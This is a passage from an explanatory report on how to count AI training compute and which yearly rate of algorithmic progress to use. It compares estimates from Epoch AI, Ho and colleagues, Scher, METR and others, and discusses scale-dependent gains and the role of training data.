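| The same, plus a tenth of the teacher's pretraining | 4.5e23 | 9 |
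| The same, plus all of the teacher's pretraining | 3.4e24 | 71 |

The third row divides the teacher's pretraining compute among ten students, because adding all of it to every student would count the same operations ten times. Two models from one developer can also each contribute to the other's training. DeepSeek-V3's post-training used outputs from a model in the R1 series, and R1 is built on DeepSeek-V3's base model, so adding their full totals counts the base model's pretraining twice.

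When a company distils a competitor's model, generating the model's outputs usually takes a small part of the compute involved. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that the Chinese company MiniMax had extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude. If each exchange contained 10,000 tokens and the model had 100 billion active parameters (both guesses), generating them would have taken 2.6e22 FLOP, less than 1% of the compute used to pretrain DeepSeek-V3. MiniMax would have gained mostly from the compute Anthropic had already used to train Claude.

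*DeepSeek-V4* describes another form, on-policy distillation. DeepSeek first trained separate specialists in areas such as mathematics and coding, each with its own reinforcement learning. It then trained a single student to match them on text the student had generated. Per token, generating the text takes 2N, running each teacher on it takes another 2N, and updating the student takes 6N. With one teacher the same size as the student, this is again 10N. The total should also include the reinforcement learning of every specialist, since the student was trained to match all of them.

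### Why missing compute looks like algorithmic progress

If an estimate omits part of a new model's compute, it overstates how fast the compute needed for a given performance has fallen, and therefore overstates algorithmic progress.

DatologyAI's results show how this can happen. The company trained a 3-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens of its curated data, using 1.8e22 FLOP. The model outperformed LFM-2.5-1.2B, a smaller model trained with 1.9e23 FLOP, so the curated data appears to have reduced training compute by a factor of about ten. But 1.8e22 is exactly 6ND for the student, so it excludes the compute used by the models that filtered and rephrased the text. If filtering and rephrasing these trillion tokens took 2e22 FLOP, the saving would be fivefold. The actual compute for this step could be much lower, especially if it is divided among many models trained on the same data.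 The total for LFM-2.5-1.2B may also leave out some compute.

If a forecaster applies the tenfold gain as a compute multiplier, that multiplier already includes the contribution of the data models, counted as better methods. Adding their compute to the physical total would count it twice, so the total and the multiplier must use the same boundary between compute and methods. Applying such gains to the leading models is also a problem because their developers may have no stronger model to learn from.

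### A rule for what to count

Estimators should count all the operations that contributed to the finished model's parameters, using active parameters throughout. This covers pretraining (including that of any base model from another developer), fine-tuning, all the terms of reinforcement learning, and generating synthetic data for this model. They should leave out failed runs, experiments and a teacher model's own pretraining, but give the teacher's name and compute if known.

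The exclusions can be large. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs made up only 10–23% of spending on research and development compute at OpenAI and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. Even a single stage can involve several trial runs. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes testing four learning rates in the supervised fine-tuning of an open model. Each run used 256 chips for 36 hours, so the four took about 37,000 chip-hours in all.

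An entry should give the compute for each stage as well as the total, and make clear what the total leaves out and which parts are guesses. The breakdown matters because the stages differ in how much capability they add per FLOP, as Epoch AI notes. Epoch AI's database includes a base model's pretraining in the total but records fine-tuning separately, so its totals may not match a developer's. For DeepSeek-V3, an entry could give 3.3e24 FLOP for pretraining and add that context extension took another 4% in chip-hours, that post-training took 0.2%, and that these figures exclude the R1-series teacher.

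## Choosing a rate of algorithmic progress

Outsiders who calculate the compute multiplier by compounding a yearly rate of algorithmic progress often use 3×, but newer estimates of that rate range from 3× to about 20×. The choice of rate can easily outweigh every correction to the operation count, because over four years 3× compounds to a multiplier of 81 and 10× to 10,000.

### Where 3× per year comes from

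Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated how quickly the compute needed to predict text equally well had fallen. They started from the equation that Hoffmann and colleagues had fitted to their training runs:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the pretraining loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain however large the model and the dataset became. The second term is the error from having a finite model, and the third is the error from having finite data. A, B, α and β are constants.

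To represent better methods, Ho and his co-authors replaced N and D with effective quantities that grow exponentially with the publication date:

N_eff = N × e^(g × t)

D_eff = D × e^(h × t)

Here t is the number of years since a reference year, and g and h are the growth rates. Suppose a 2018 model and a 2022 model have the same number of parameters and training tokens, but the 2022 model has a lower loss. The fit attributes the difference to four years of progress, and finds the g and h that best explain all such differences at once.

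Since training compute is about 6ND, effective compute is proportional to N_eff × D_eff and grows at the rate g + h. It therefore doubles every ln 2 / (g + h) years. Suppose, using invented numbers, that effective parameters double every 28 months and effective data every 12 months. After 8.4 months, effective parameters have grown by a factor of 1.23 and effective data by a factor of 1.62. The product is 2, so effective compute doubles every 8.4 months.

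Ho and his co-authors used data from 2012 to 2023 on three standard collections of test text: WikiText-103, WikiText-2 and Penn Treebank. Over 400 models had scores on these collections, and about 231 of them also had a known date, parameter count and dataset size. The main analysis used at most three models from each paper so that a few papers wouldn't dominate. Ho and his co-authors compared about 90 versions of the equation by how well each predicted the scores of models left out of the fit. Their preferred version drops E, which they couldn't estimate reliably from the data, and lets A and B differ between the test collections.

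In that version, the median doubling time was 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Pooling the ten best versions gave a median of 7.8 months. A doubling time of m months corresponds to a yearly factor of 2^(12/m):

| Doubling time | Yearly factor | Multiplier after four years |
|---|---|---|
| 8.4 months (preferred version) | 2.69 | 52 |
| 8 months (the usual summary) | 2.83 | 64 |
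| 7.8 months (ten best versions) | 2.90 | 71 |
| 7.6 months (rounded to 3× per year) | 3 | 81 |

Rounding 2.69 up to 3 increases a four-year multiplier by more than half. This is small compared with the statistical uncertainty, but it is a reason not to quote the result to two digits.

### The wider interval

The original confidence interval converts to 1.8× to 6.3× per year. Parker Whitfill, an economist at MIT, later found a bug in the study's code. Fixing it changed the numbers very little, according to a 2026 post in Epoch AI's *Gradient Updates* newsletter by Anson Ho, the study's joint first author. But updating the data widened the 95% interval to 1.5× to 64×, although the central estimate is still 3×. The compute needed for a given performance would halve every 20 months at the lower end of that interval and every two months at the upper end.

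In the 2024 paper, several equations already fitted the data about equally well but implied very different rates. The interval for its ten best equations ran from a doubling time of 1.5 months to one of 17.6 months, or from 256× down to 1.6× per year.

The rate of algorithmic progress is hard to estimate because developers introduced better methods and larger training runs at the same time, which leaves a regression little basis for separating their effects. The equation also does not account for differences between developers or between scales of training.

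Ho and colleagues warn against compounding their own rate over long periods. Doing so from 2014 to 2023 implies a 22,000-fold saving, but no comparison in their data shows even a 10,000-fold saving. They also checked whether progress had sped up by estimating separate rates before and after each year from 2016 to 2020. The later period was faster every time, but the difference was pronounced only for the 2017 cutoff, and the test was too weak to rule out smaller changes.

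### Drawing a line through the cheapest models

The other common method does not use an equation for the loss. A researcher picks a level of performance and lists the models that reached it, with their release dates and training compute. The researcher keeps only the models that used less compute than every earlier model on the list, then fits a line to the logarithm of their compute against release date. The slope of the line gives the yearly rate.

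OpenAI used an early form of this method in *AI and efficiency*, with the accuracy of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, as the fixed level. The compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold, halving about every 16 months, which is an efficiency gain of 1.68× per year. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, showed that this kind of estimate depends heavily on the chosen level and could vary by about a factor of ten. Early models could have reached an easy level with a little more compute, so better methods seem to save little, but they might have needed enormous amounts to reach a hard level, which makes the apparent saving huge. Their own statistical model, a forerunner of the one for language, gave a halving time of nine months for image classification (95% interval 4 to 25 months), or about 2.5× per year.

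The best-known recent use of the method is *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI. The paper covers models from 2023 to 2025 and combines Epoch AI's compute estimates with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. Scher drew a separate line for every fifth point on the index. The median slope was 16× per year, and an average weighted toward the index levels he trusted most was 57×, which he rounded to 60×.

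One of his checks shows the calculation with just two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and took roughly a tenth of the training compute, yet it scored higher. A tenfold saving in 7.5 months corresponds to

10^(12/7.5) ≈ 40× per year.

The newer model reasons at length before answering and cost more to run in total, so extra inference compute offset part of the saving in training compute. But reasoning can't be the whole explanation, because the two base models also performed about equally well before any post-training. Training on text from stronger models could account for some of the rest.

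With so few points per line, one unusual model can produce an absurd rate. Scher's line for an index score of 45 has a slope of 30,000× per year, while the line for 50 rests on two models and has a slope of only 2×. In a more extreme case from Epoch AI's post, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and matched it with about a fifth of the training compute. Compounded over twelve months, that fivefold reduction would be 5^12, or 244 million× per year. The median is much less sensitive to such cases than the average, so the median of 16× summarizes Scher's data better.

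### Does Scher's result depend on Llama and Grok?

One critic of the post argued that Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 drove the high figures. Many people believe the developers of these models used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. If such a model is the first to reach some score, the next developer to reach it will seem to have made a breakthrough, even if it used methods that were already common.

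Scher reran the analysis without either model. The weighted average fell from 57× to 44× per year, and the median stayed at 16×. He also pointed to the lines for index scores of 30, 35 and 40, which don't involve these models and have slopes of 16× to 26×. The critic accepted that the original claim was wrong, but noted that the average had still moved a lot, probably because of one model, Grok 3.

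This exchange left other objections unanswered. Developers increasingly tune their models to well-known benchmarks, test questions leak into training data, and newer models use more inference compute to get their scores. All three make the training methods look more efficient than they are. Leaving out closed models whose compute is unknown can also distort the lines, in either direction. For example, OpenAI's o1 might have reached Grok 3's level first and with less compute, in which case including it would have made that line less steep.

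Scher corrected a passage about how many benchmark scores each ECI value is based on, but this did not affect the rates, and he kept the headline range of 16× to 60×. His overall judgement was always lower than the title suggests, at 20× per year with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

Scher and the critic disagreed less than their argument made it seem. Both forecast the least compute that would be needed to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp one year after its release in September 2025. That model was trained with about 3.8e24 FLOP. Scher predicted 1.9e23 FLOP, a 20-fold reduction, and the critic predicted about 3e23, a 13-fold reduction. The critic expected benchmark scores to overstate the real reduction, but agreed that 3× was too low for this kind of progress.

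"This kind" matters because Scher was measuring catch-up, which is how fast the compute needed to match an existing model falls. Later developers can train on the existing model's outputs, and they know that the goal is achievable. A developer trying to build the strongest model so far has neither advantage. The effective compute of such a model depends on how much compute older methods would have needed to reach a level that nobody had reached with them, and a list of past releases doesn't contain that figure.

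### Newer estimates

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, replaced the loss with a general capability score. They fitted an equation to 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks:

benchmark score = σ(a × (C − d))

C is the model's capability, d is the benchmark's difficulty, and a sets how sharply scores rise with capability. σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Epoch AI uses the same approach with a different scale for the ECI. The fit uses neither release dates nor training compute, so researchers can compare capability with both afterwards without having assumed a relationship.

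On the paper's capability scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, and the best available model's score rose by about 0.55 per year. Estimating a rate of algorithmic progress from these scores takes two steps. The first is to measure how much capability rises with compute when the methods stay the same, using models from one family that differ mainly in size. The second is to measure how much capability at a fixed amount of compute rises each year. The first result can then be used to convert this yearly gain into an equivalent increase in compute.

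The conversion is very sensitive to how much capability rises with compute. In a made-up example, capability at fixed compute rises by 0.4 units per year. If ten times the compute adds 0.5 units, algorithmic progress is 10^(0.4/0.5), or 6.3× per year. If it adds only 0.3 units, algorithmic progress is 10^(0.4/0.3), or 22× per year. The paper's main estimate was 6× per year, and it used only 12 Llama models for this conversion. The intervals for different model families ran from 2× to 50×.

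The same paper also tried an ordinary regression on all the models, which gave 20×, and a version of the fixed-performance method, which gave 10×. Its three answers cover most of the range found in the literature:

| Estimate | Method | What it counts | Rate per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Statistical model of loss | Pretraining only, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5× to 64× (95%, updated data) |
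| Ho and colleagues, 2025, main estimate | Statistical model of capability | Mostly pretraining | 6× | 2× to 50× (95%, across model families) |
| The same, ordinary regression | Statistical model of capability | Mostly pretraining | 20× | 7× to 40× (95%) |
| The same, direct observation | Lines at fixed capability | Mostly pretraining | 10× | 2× to 400× (range of results) |
| MIRI (Scher), 2025, median | Lines at fixed capability | Catch-up, mostly pretraining | 16× | None for the median |
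| The same, overall judgement | Judgement | Catch-up | 20× | 2× to 200× (80%) |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, 2025 | Statistical model of task length | Mostly pretraining | 3× | 2× to 40× (95%) |
| Dario Amodei, 2025 | Informal guess | Not specified | About 4× | None |
| Anson Ho for Epoch AI, 2026 | Judgement | All training, including post-training | 10× | 2× to 50× (80%) |

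The estimate from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, by Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker, measures performance by the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the 4× figure in a January 2025 essay about DeepSeek without publishing a calculation. The figure is the view of someone with access to a leading developer's internal results, but outsiders can't check it.

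The intervals aren't directly comparable. A 95% interval from a regression covers only the uncertainty in fitting the equation, assuming the equation is right. The 80% intervals are personal judgements that also allow for the method being wrong. Both best guesses are in the middle of their intervals on a logarithmic scale. Anson Ho's is 10×, in a range of 2× to 50×, and Scher's is 20×, in a range of 2× to 200×.

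These nine rates are also not fully independent. Several share Epoch AI's compute figures, and Anson Ho was an author of both Ho papers and the 2026 post. Their rough agreement that progress is several-fold per year is still evidence, because they use different measures of performance (loss, benchmark scores and task length), which needn't all have given high rates. Ho also mentions a simple comparison between two OpenAI models. The small gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but did far better on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Using the scores of other GPT models to convert this improvement into compute gives a rate of 2× to 5× per year.

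### How much post-training adds

The 2024 study deliberately excluded post-training. The three 2025 studies in the table include some of its benefits because they score finished models. But their compute figures mostly cover pretraining, so gains from uncounted reinforcement learning can be mistaken for gains from better methods. Scher thought post-training took less than 10% as much compute as pretraining for the vast majority of his models, which would make the error small. That share may be much higher for models from 2026, as Cursor's disclosures show.

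Evidence on post-training by itself is thin. Epoch AI's post lists three estimates:

- A 2023 paper by Tom Davidson and colleagues found that individual post-training techniques were usually worth as much as 5 to 30 times more training compute.
- Ho and a co-author found in 2025 that the first reasoning models had gained roughly a factor of ten on science and mathematics benchmarks.
- Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gave 3× per year as an informal estimate, with no reasoning.

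Only the last of these is a yearly rate. The others measure single improvements, so compounding a tenfold gain from reasoning models annually would be correct only if an equally large discovery followed every year.

If pretraining and post-training methods each improve 3× per year and the gains multiply, the combined rate is 9× per year. This is close to Anson Ho's best guess of 10×, but he doesn't derive it that way, and one of the two 3× rates is Anthropic's unexplained figure. Ho says his guess might change from one day to the next. Its main advantage over the regressions is that it is meant to cover improvements in all of a current model's training methods, which is what most people want to know.

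### The faster pace since October 2025

All the estimates with a known dataset stop in 2025 or earlier, and there are signs that progress has sped up since. The most detailed evidence is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and its staff had access to Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

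The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR suggests that the index may have understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

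Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports two further limits that METR acknowledges. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement, and growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. The shape of the trend is also open to dispute. dprkay (2026) replotted METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* on LessWrong and found that a sudden jump with Anthropic's larger Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, fitted the data quite well.

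It would be a mistake to respond by doubling the rate of algorithmic progress from 3× to 6×. METR measured index points per year, and a point on such an index corresponds to a percentage increase in effective compute, if it corresponds to compute at all. Suppose that every tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of points. Doubling the pace then means squaring the yearly growth in effective compute. That growth has two parts, physical compute and methods, and METR is confident that physical compute did not start growing faster. Better methods would have to supply the whole increase:

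new rate = (physical growth × old rate)^s / physical growth,

where s is the speed-up in index points. The table applies this to METR's central figure and to the two alternatives it considered plausible.

| Assumed yearly growth before the speed-up | s = 1.3 | s = 2 | s = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical compute constant, methods 3× | 4× | 9× | 27× |
| Physical compute 4×, methods 3× | 6× | 36× | 432× |
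| Physical compute 4×, methods 10× | 30× | 400× | 16,000× |

The fourfold growth in physical compute is close to the long-run trend that the 2024 study cites, a doubling every six months. Since Anthropic's actual growth isn't public, another approach is to assume what share of progress comes from methods. *My picture of the present in AI* gives a guess of perhaps 60–80% for AI progress overall. If methods accounted for that share at an old rate of 3×, a doubled pace of overall progress would imply a new rate of 12× to 19×.

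None of these numbers is a usable estimate, because the spread from 4× to 16,000× comes from three inputs that outsiders don't know. The assumption behind the formula is also doubtful, since reinforcement learning can raise scores on checkable tasks by many points with relatively little compute, as it did for OpenAI's o1 over GPT-4o with no change in pretraining loss. An index can therefore rise faster because developers moved their effort to a stage of training that raises scores with less compute.

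Anthropic gave METR historical figures for algorithmic efficiency in both pretraining and reinforcement learning, according to a list quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi. But Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

An earlier speed-up raises the same problem. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score grew almost twice as fast in the two years from April 2024 as in the two years before. The change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a similar change on three of four measures. This speed-up came just after the 2024 study's data ends, so it is a reason to doubt that 3× still holds, but we can't work out the new rate from it.

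### Which rate to use

The shorter the gap between the baseline date and the model's release, the less the choice matters:

| Yearly rate | Six months | One year | Two years | Four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 1.7 | 3 | 9 | 81 |
| 6× | 2.4 | 6 | 36 | 1,296 |
| 10× | 3.2 | 10 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 20× | 4.5 | 20 | 400 | 160,000 |

Raising the assumed rate of algorithmic progress from 3× to 10× per year less than doubles the estimate of effective compute if the baseline is six months old, but multiplies it by more than 100 if the baseline is four years old. The six-month difference is well within the error of many estimates of physical compute. An estimator who can choose the baseline should therefore choose a recent one.

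For models released up to 2023 and judged by pretraining loss, 3× is the natural choice because the 2024 study measured that rate. It should multiply only pretraining compute. It is also the right rate for reproducing a forecast that uses it, or comparing with one, even if the true rate is different, because using different rates would create differences between the effective compute totals that are unrelated to the models.

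For finished models from 2024 and 2025, judged on benchmarks, 10× a year is a better starting point, with a range of 2× to 50×. This rate includes gains from post-training, so the physical compute total should include post-training too. An estimator who wants a rate from a published regression can use 6× a year, as long as they report its interval. Applying 10× to earlier years is harder to justify. It would imply a nearly million-fold efficiency gain between GPT-2 in 2019 and DeepSeek-V3 almost six years later, which Anson Ho himself finds hard to believe from changes in model design and training algorithms alone.

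An estimate with a baseline before 2024 may therefore need two rates. From January 2022 to January 2026, two years at 3× per year and two at 10× per year give a multiplier of 900. Using a single rate for all four years gives 81 at 3× and 10,000 at 10×. The combined figure assumes that post-training methods added little before 2024, and the estimator should state this assumption.

The catch-up rate is the one to use for questions about how capabilities spread. For example, a regulator might want to know when a developer with a tenth of the compute could match today's best model. That would take about nine months at 20× per year and just over two years at 3×. Scher's 80% interval of 2× to 200× gives a range of about five months to more than three years. The catch-up rate is a poor choice for estimating the effective compute of the best model, because part of the saving comes from having a stronger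 model to learn from.

The low and high ends of the range have to be compounded along with the central rate. If the true rate is 2× per year rather than 10×, it is presumably 2× in both years of a two-year gap, so the multiplier is 4 instead of 100. At 50× per year, it is 2,500. Treating each year's error as independent would understate the uncertainty.

For models released since late 2025, the evidence favours a higher rate than before but doesn't establish a specific one. The safest approach is to use the 2024–2025 rate up to October 2025 and then show results for at least two later rates, such as 10× and 30× per year. For a model released in October 2026, the multiplier is three times larger at 30× than at 10×.

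## What the yearly rate measures

Using a date-based multiplier means assuming that every developer has equally good methods and that those methods help training runs of every size equally. Small training experiments now suggest that the benefit varies with the size of the run, and comparisons of published models show that some developers have better methods than others.

### Gains that grow with scale

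In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues looked for the individual techniques whose gains could multiply to the 22,000-fold gain implied by the 2024 study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues.

Researchers started with a modern Transformer of 3.6 million parameters and replaced one component at a time with its older equivalent. After each change, they retuned the training settings and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a fixed loss. Each technique saved less than a factor of four. For example, a newer way of encoding word order saved 1.44×, and a newer activation function (the non-linear step in each feed-forward block) saved 1.17×. The savings also overlapped. Multiplying the separate results for one group of techniques predicted a gain of 3.55×, but reverting the whole group at once multiplied the compute needed by only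 1.33.

Together, the changes they tested, including replacing the LSTM with the Transformer, gave a 6.3× gain at about 1e15 FLOP. An LSTM reads text in order and carries a running summary forward, whereas a Transformer can look back at every earlier token directly. Adding other papers' estimates for mixture-of-experts models (2×), better datasets (3×) and better tokenizers (1.6×) raised the total to 60×, which was still more than 350 times too small.

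The team then repeated the comparison at different scales. They trained Transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of 1.6 to 11.2 million on the same web text, and fitted a curve to the lowest loss each design reached at each amount of compute. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew to 26× at 3e16 FLOP. A modern Transformer's advantage over one with 2017 components hardly changed with scale.

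An advantage grows in this way when two curves have different slopes. Suppose the LSTM's loss, above the minimum that no model can beat, falls in proportion to C^(−a), where C is training compute, and the Transformer's falls in proportion to C^(−b). Setting the two losses equal gives

compute multiplier = constant × C^(b/a − 1).

If a and b are equal, the multiplier is the same at every scale. The two measurements imply an exponent of about 0.42, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the Transformer's advantage by 2.6. Extrapolating this trend to 1e23 FLOP gives roughly 14,000×, and doubling that for mixture-of-experts models gives 28,000×. Gundlach and his co-authors extrapolated from their full curves and got 21,400× for 2025, when their trend line for leading models was close to 1e23 FLOP.

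Two changes account for 91% of that gain, measured on a logarithmic scale because the gains multiply. The switch from LSTMs to Transformers contributed 846×. The other change came from Hoffmann and colleagues, who rebalanced model size and data, correcting Kaplan and colleagues' advice to favour size. Following that advice wasted more compute as budgets grew, and the correction contributed nearly 10× by 2025. All the other techniques together contributed about 2.5×.

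A revised version of the paper, from November 2026, keeps this pattern but halves the total for 2023:

| Gain | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer over LSTM, smallest scale compared | 6.3× | 7.9× |
| Transformer over LSTM, larger scale | 26× | 29× |
| LSTM to Transformer, extrapolated to 1.3e22 FLOP | 725× | 352× |
| Corrected balance of size and data, at 1.3e22 FLOP | 3.7× | 3.7× |
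| All innovations, at 1.3e22 FLOP | 6,930× | 3,360× |
| Share due to the two changes | 89% | 88% |

The size of the revision shows how fragile the extrapolation is. Anson Ho raises this objection in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which gives 10× a year as his best guess. The experiments stopped at 1e18 FLOP, and below 1e17 for the LSTMs, so estimating a figure for 1e23 FLOP means extending the curves by at least five orders of magnitude. If the Transformer's advantage doubled with each tenfold increase in compute, instead of growing 2.6-fold, it would be 2,400× at 1e23 FLOP rather than 14,000×. The revised paper's sensitivity analysis gives values from 485× to 35,860×.

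The slope may well be too steep. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) used the translation results in the original Transformer paper to estimate a gain of 20× to 50×, while Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to 91× for the same year, 2017. The comparison is loose because the models compared with the Transformer in the original paper weren't all LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues also concede that researchers have studied LSTM scaling very little and that better tuning might narrow the gap. But the measured growth between 1e15 and 3e16 FLOP is enough to rule out a single multiplier for all scales.

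### Why small models gain less

If gains grow with scale, part of the progress a regression attributes to time comes from larger training runs. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, gives an example in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). Suppose the whole field switched to Transformers in 2018 and then changed only the size of its training runs. If the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM was ten times larger at 2025 scales than at 2018 scales, the 2024 study's method would give an estimate of tenfold algorithmic progress over those seven years, or about 40% a year.

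A commenter on the post objected that the 2024 study had models of many sizes from each year, so its regression should have revealed whether later models were no better than earlier ones with the same compute. That is right in principle, but the study's data barely separate the effect of compute from that of date. The 2025 study by Ho and colleagues couldn't test for the effect either, because too few of its starting models covered a wide enough range of compute.

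Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses the first version's figures to work out the consequence for small models. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency improved 21,400-fold (3.5× a year) for a developer that kept up with the largest training runs, but only 155-fold (1.9× a year) for one that stayed at 1e18 FLOP. Compounding 3× a year over the same eight years gives a multiplier of about 6,600, which is 42 times too high for the small model. Nearly all of the 155× comes from the switch to Transformers, so the small model's true multiplier would be far lower with a baseline of 2018 or later.

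*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme example of how the benefit of better algorithms can depend on compute. The usual model is C = A × T, where C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the training compute. The alternative is C = min(A, T) × T, in which better algorithms do nothing for a developer that can't afford more compute once A exceeds T. A developer with 1,000 units of compute gets the same result whether A is 1,000 or a million. Real methods are somewhere between the two formulas.

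The baseline also has to identify a method as well as a date. Gundlach and his co-authors consider a series of mixture-of-experts models, each trained with the largest budget of its year. Measured against LSTMs, the multiplier grows 63% a year. Measured against dense Transformers it stays at 2×, so the growth rate is zero. A 2016 baseline implicitly compares a model with LSTMs and a 2018 baseline with Transformers, and the two can give very different rates for the same models. (The constant 2× is itself doubtful. Forethought cites two studies in which the advantage of mixture-of-experts models also grows with compute, reaching 7× at 1e22 FLOP in one and 20× at 1e20 in the other.)

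### Better data or better algorithms

Most estimates of algorithmic progress count every gain that doesn't come from compute, including gains from better training text. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that better text accounts for most of these gains. His main example is Qwen3, Alibaba's 2025 model family, which has nearly the same architecture and training setup as Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 but performs far better. By then, developers had moved from lightly filtered web pages to text written or selected to teach the skills that benchmarks measure. He also points to the data-labelling companies Scale AI and Surge AI, each with revenue of around $1 billion, mostly from AI labs as far as he can tell. Millidge admits that he is arguing from experience and offers little detailed evidence, but he proposes testing the claim by training old and new recipes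 on both old and new data with equal compute.

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, and a co-author published such a test in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026). They chose a public training recipe and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on the combinations with up to 1e19 FLOP, and scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 1e19 FLOP, the 2025 dataset reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and the 2025 recipe by a factor of 3.7.

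Changing both together improved efficiency by 1.57× a year, or about 15× over the six years. Multiplying the two separate gains would give 44×, so here too the savings seem to overlap. The yearly rate of 1.57× is also about half the usual 3×.

These results support Millidge for small models, but data may matter less at the frontier. Large models have more capacity to spare for bad text, and a developer that filters heavily may run out of text and have to repeat it. Forethought cites a paper in which filtering helped at low compute and hurt at high compute. Recipe improvements may also help more in large runs, because many of the improvements are meant to keep such runs stable. The ratio of 12 to 3.7 therefore can't be assumed to hold for a model trained with 1e25 FLOP.

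Byrnes reaches a similar view from the other side, by asking how much the algorithms could have contributed. He guesses that, apart from the Transformer itself, improvements to the core learning algorithm have been worth less than 10× since 2018, or about 30% a year. The most detailed reply, from a commenter on the post, had three parts:

- Gundlach and his co-authors tested about six innovations, while the field has produced more than 40. The commenter credited one of the others, an optimiser called Muon, with about 2×.
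- An early draft of Byrnes's post allowed up to 20× for software that makes better use of chips. Published utilisation figures for large training runs from 2019 to 2025 all lie between 30% and 55%.
- DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, matched two 2023 model families, Cerebras-GPT and Pythia, on the benchmark HellaSwag with about a tenth of the compute. None of the three used distillation or data aimed at benchmarks.

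Byrnes accepted the utilisation figures and raised his guess for the core algorithm to the current 10×. A co-author of the Gundlach paper replied that most of the untested innovations appeared after the period the paper covers, 2012 to mid-2023. The Gopher comparison is the weakest of the three as evidence of better algorithms, because better data could explain Gopher's lead. Its training data included about 20 times as much text from books as the dataset behind the other two.

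Another commenter questioned whether dividing data from algorithms makes sense. Reinforcement learning needs suitable problems to train on, but those problems were useless until someone invented the training method, and synthetic text is data produced by a better algorithm. The division doesn't matter much for a compute multiplier that includes both, but it does matter for deciding which estimates the data argument affects. The 2024 study measured loss on fixed test collections, and Byrnes points out that better training data lowers this loss only slightly. Better data is therefore a good explanation for the high rates in studies of benchmark scores, but the 3× measured from loss is better explained by gains that grow with scale.

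### The falling cost of GPT-2

GPT-2 provides a fixed target for checking these rates. OpenAI trained it in 2019 on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for a week, for about $43,000. In January 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, reported that his open-source project nanochat could exceed GPT-2's score on a set of 22 tests after three hours of training on eight H100s, for about $73. The cost had fallen 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5× a year.

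Some of that is cheaper hardware, which effective compute doesn't include. Byrnes takes Epoch AI's estimate that FLOP per dollar rises 30% a year, or 6× over the period. He then guesses that the remaining 100× consists of 5× from learning algorithms, 2.5× from software that makes better use of the chips, and 8× from better data. The 2.5× doesn't belong in the multiplier either, because higher utilisation makes the same operations finish sooner without reducing their number.

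| What the figure includes | Gain over seven years | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| The whole fall in cost | 600× | 2.5× |
| Without cheaper hardware | 100× | 1.9× |
| Without cheaper hardware or better use of chips | 40× | 1.7× |
| Learning algorithms alone | 5× | 1.3× |

Only the first row is a measurement. The second depends on a general price trend, and the last two on Byrnes's guesses, which he chose to see whether his account could fit the total. Still, 1.7× a year is close to the 1.57× that Patel and his co-author measured at similarly small scales. Growth of 3× a year would have compounded to 2,187× over seven years.

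If gains grow with scale, the rate should be lower here, because GPT-2 is tiny by current standards. The comparison also leaves out the largest single improvement, the Transformer, because GPT-2 already used it. Even the 40× figure may overstate general progress, because Nanochat is trained on filtered educational web pages, which suit tests of knowledge and reasoning better than GPT-2's collection of pages linked from Reddit.

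### Differences between developers

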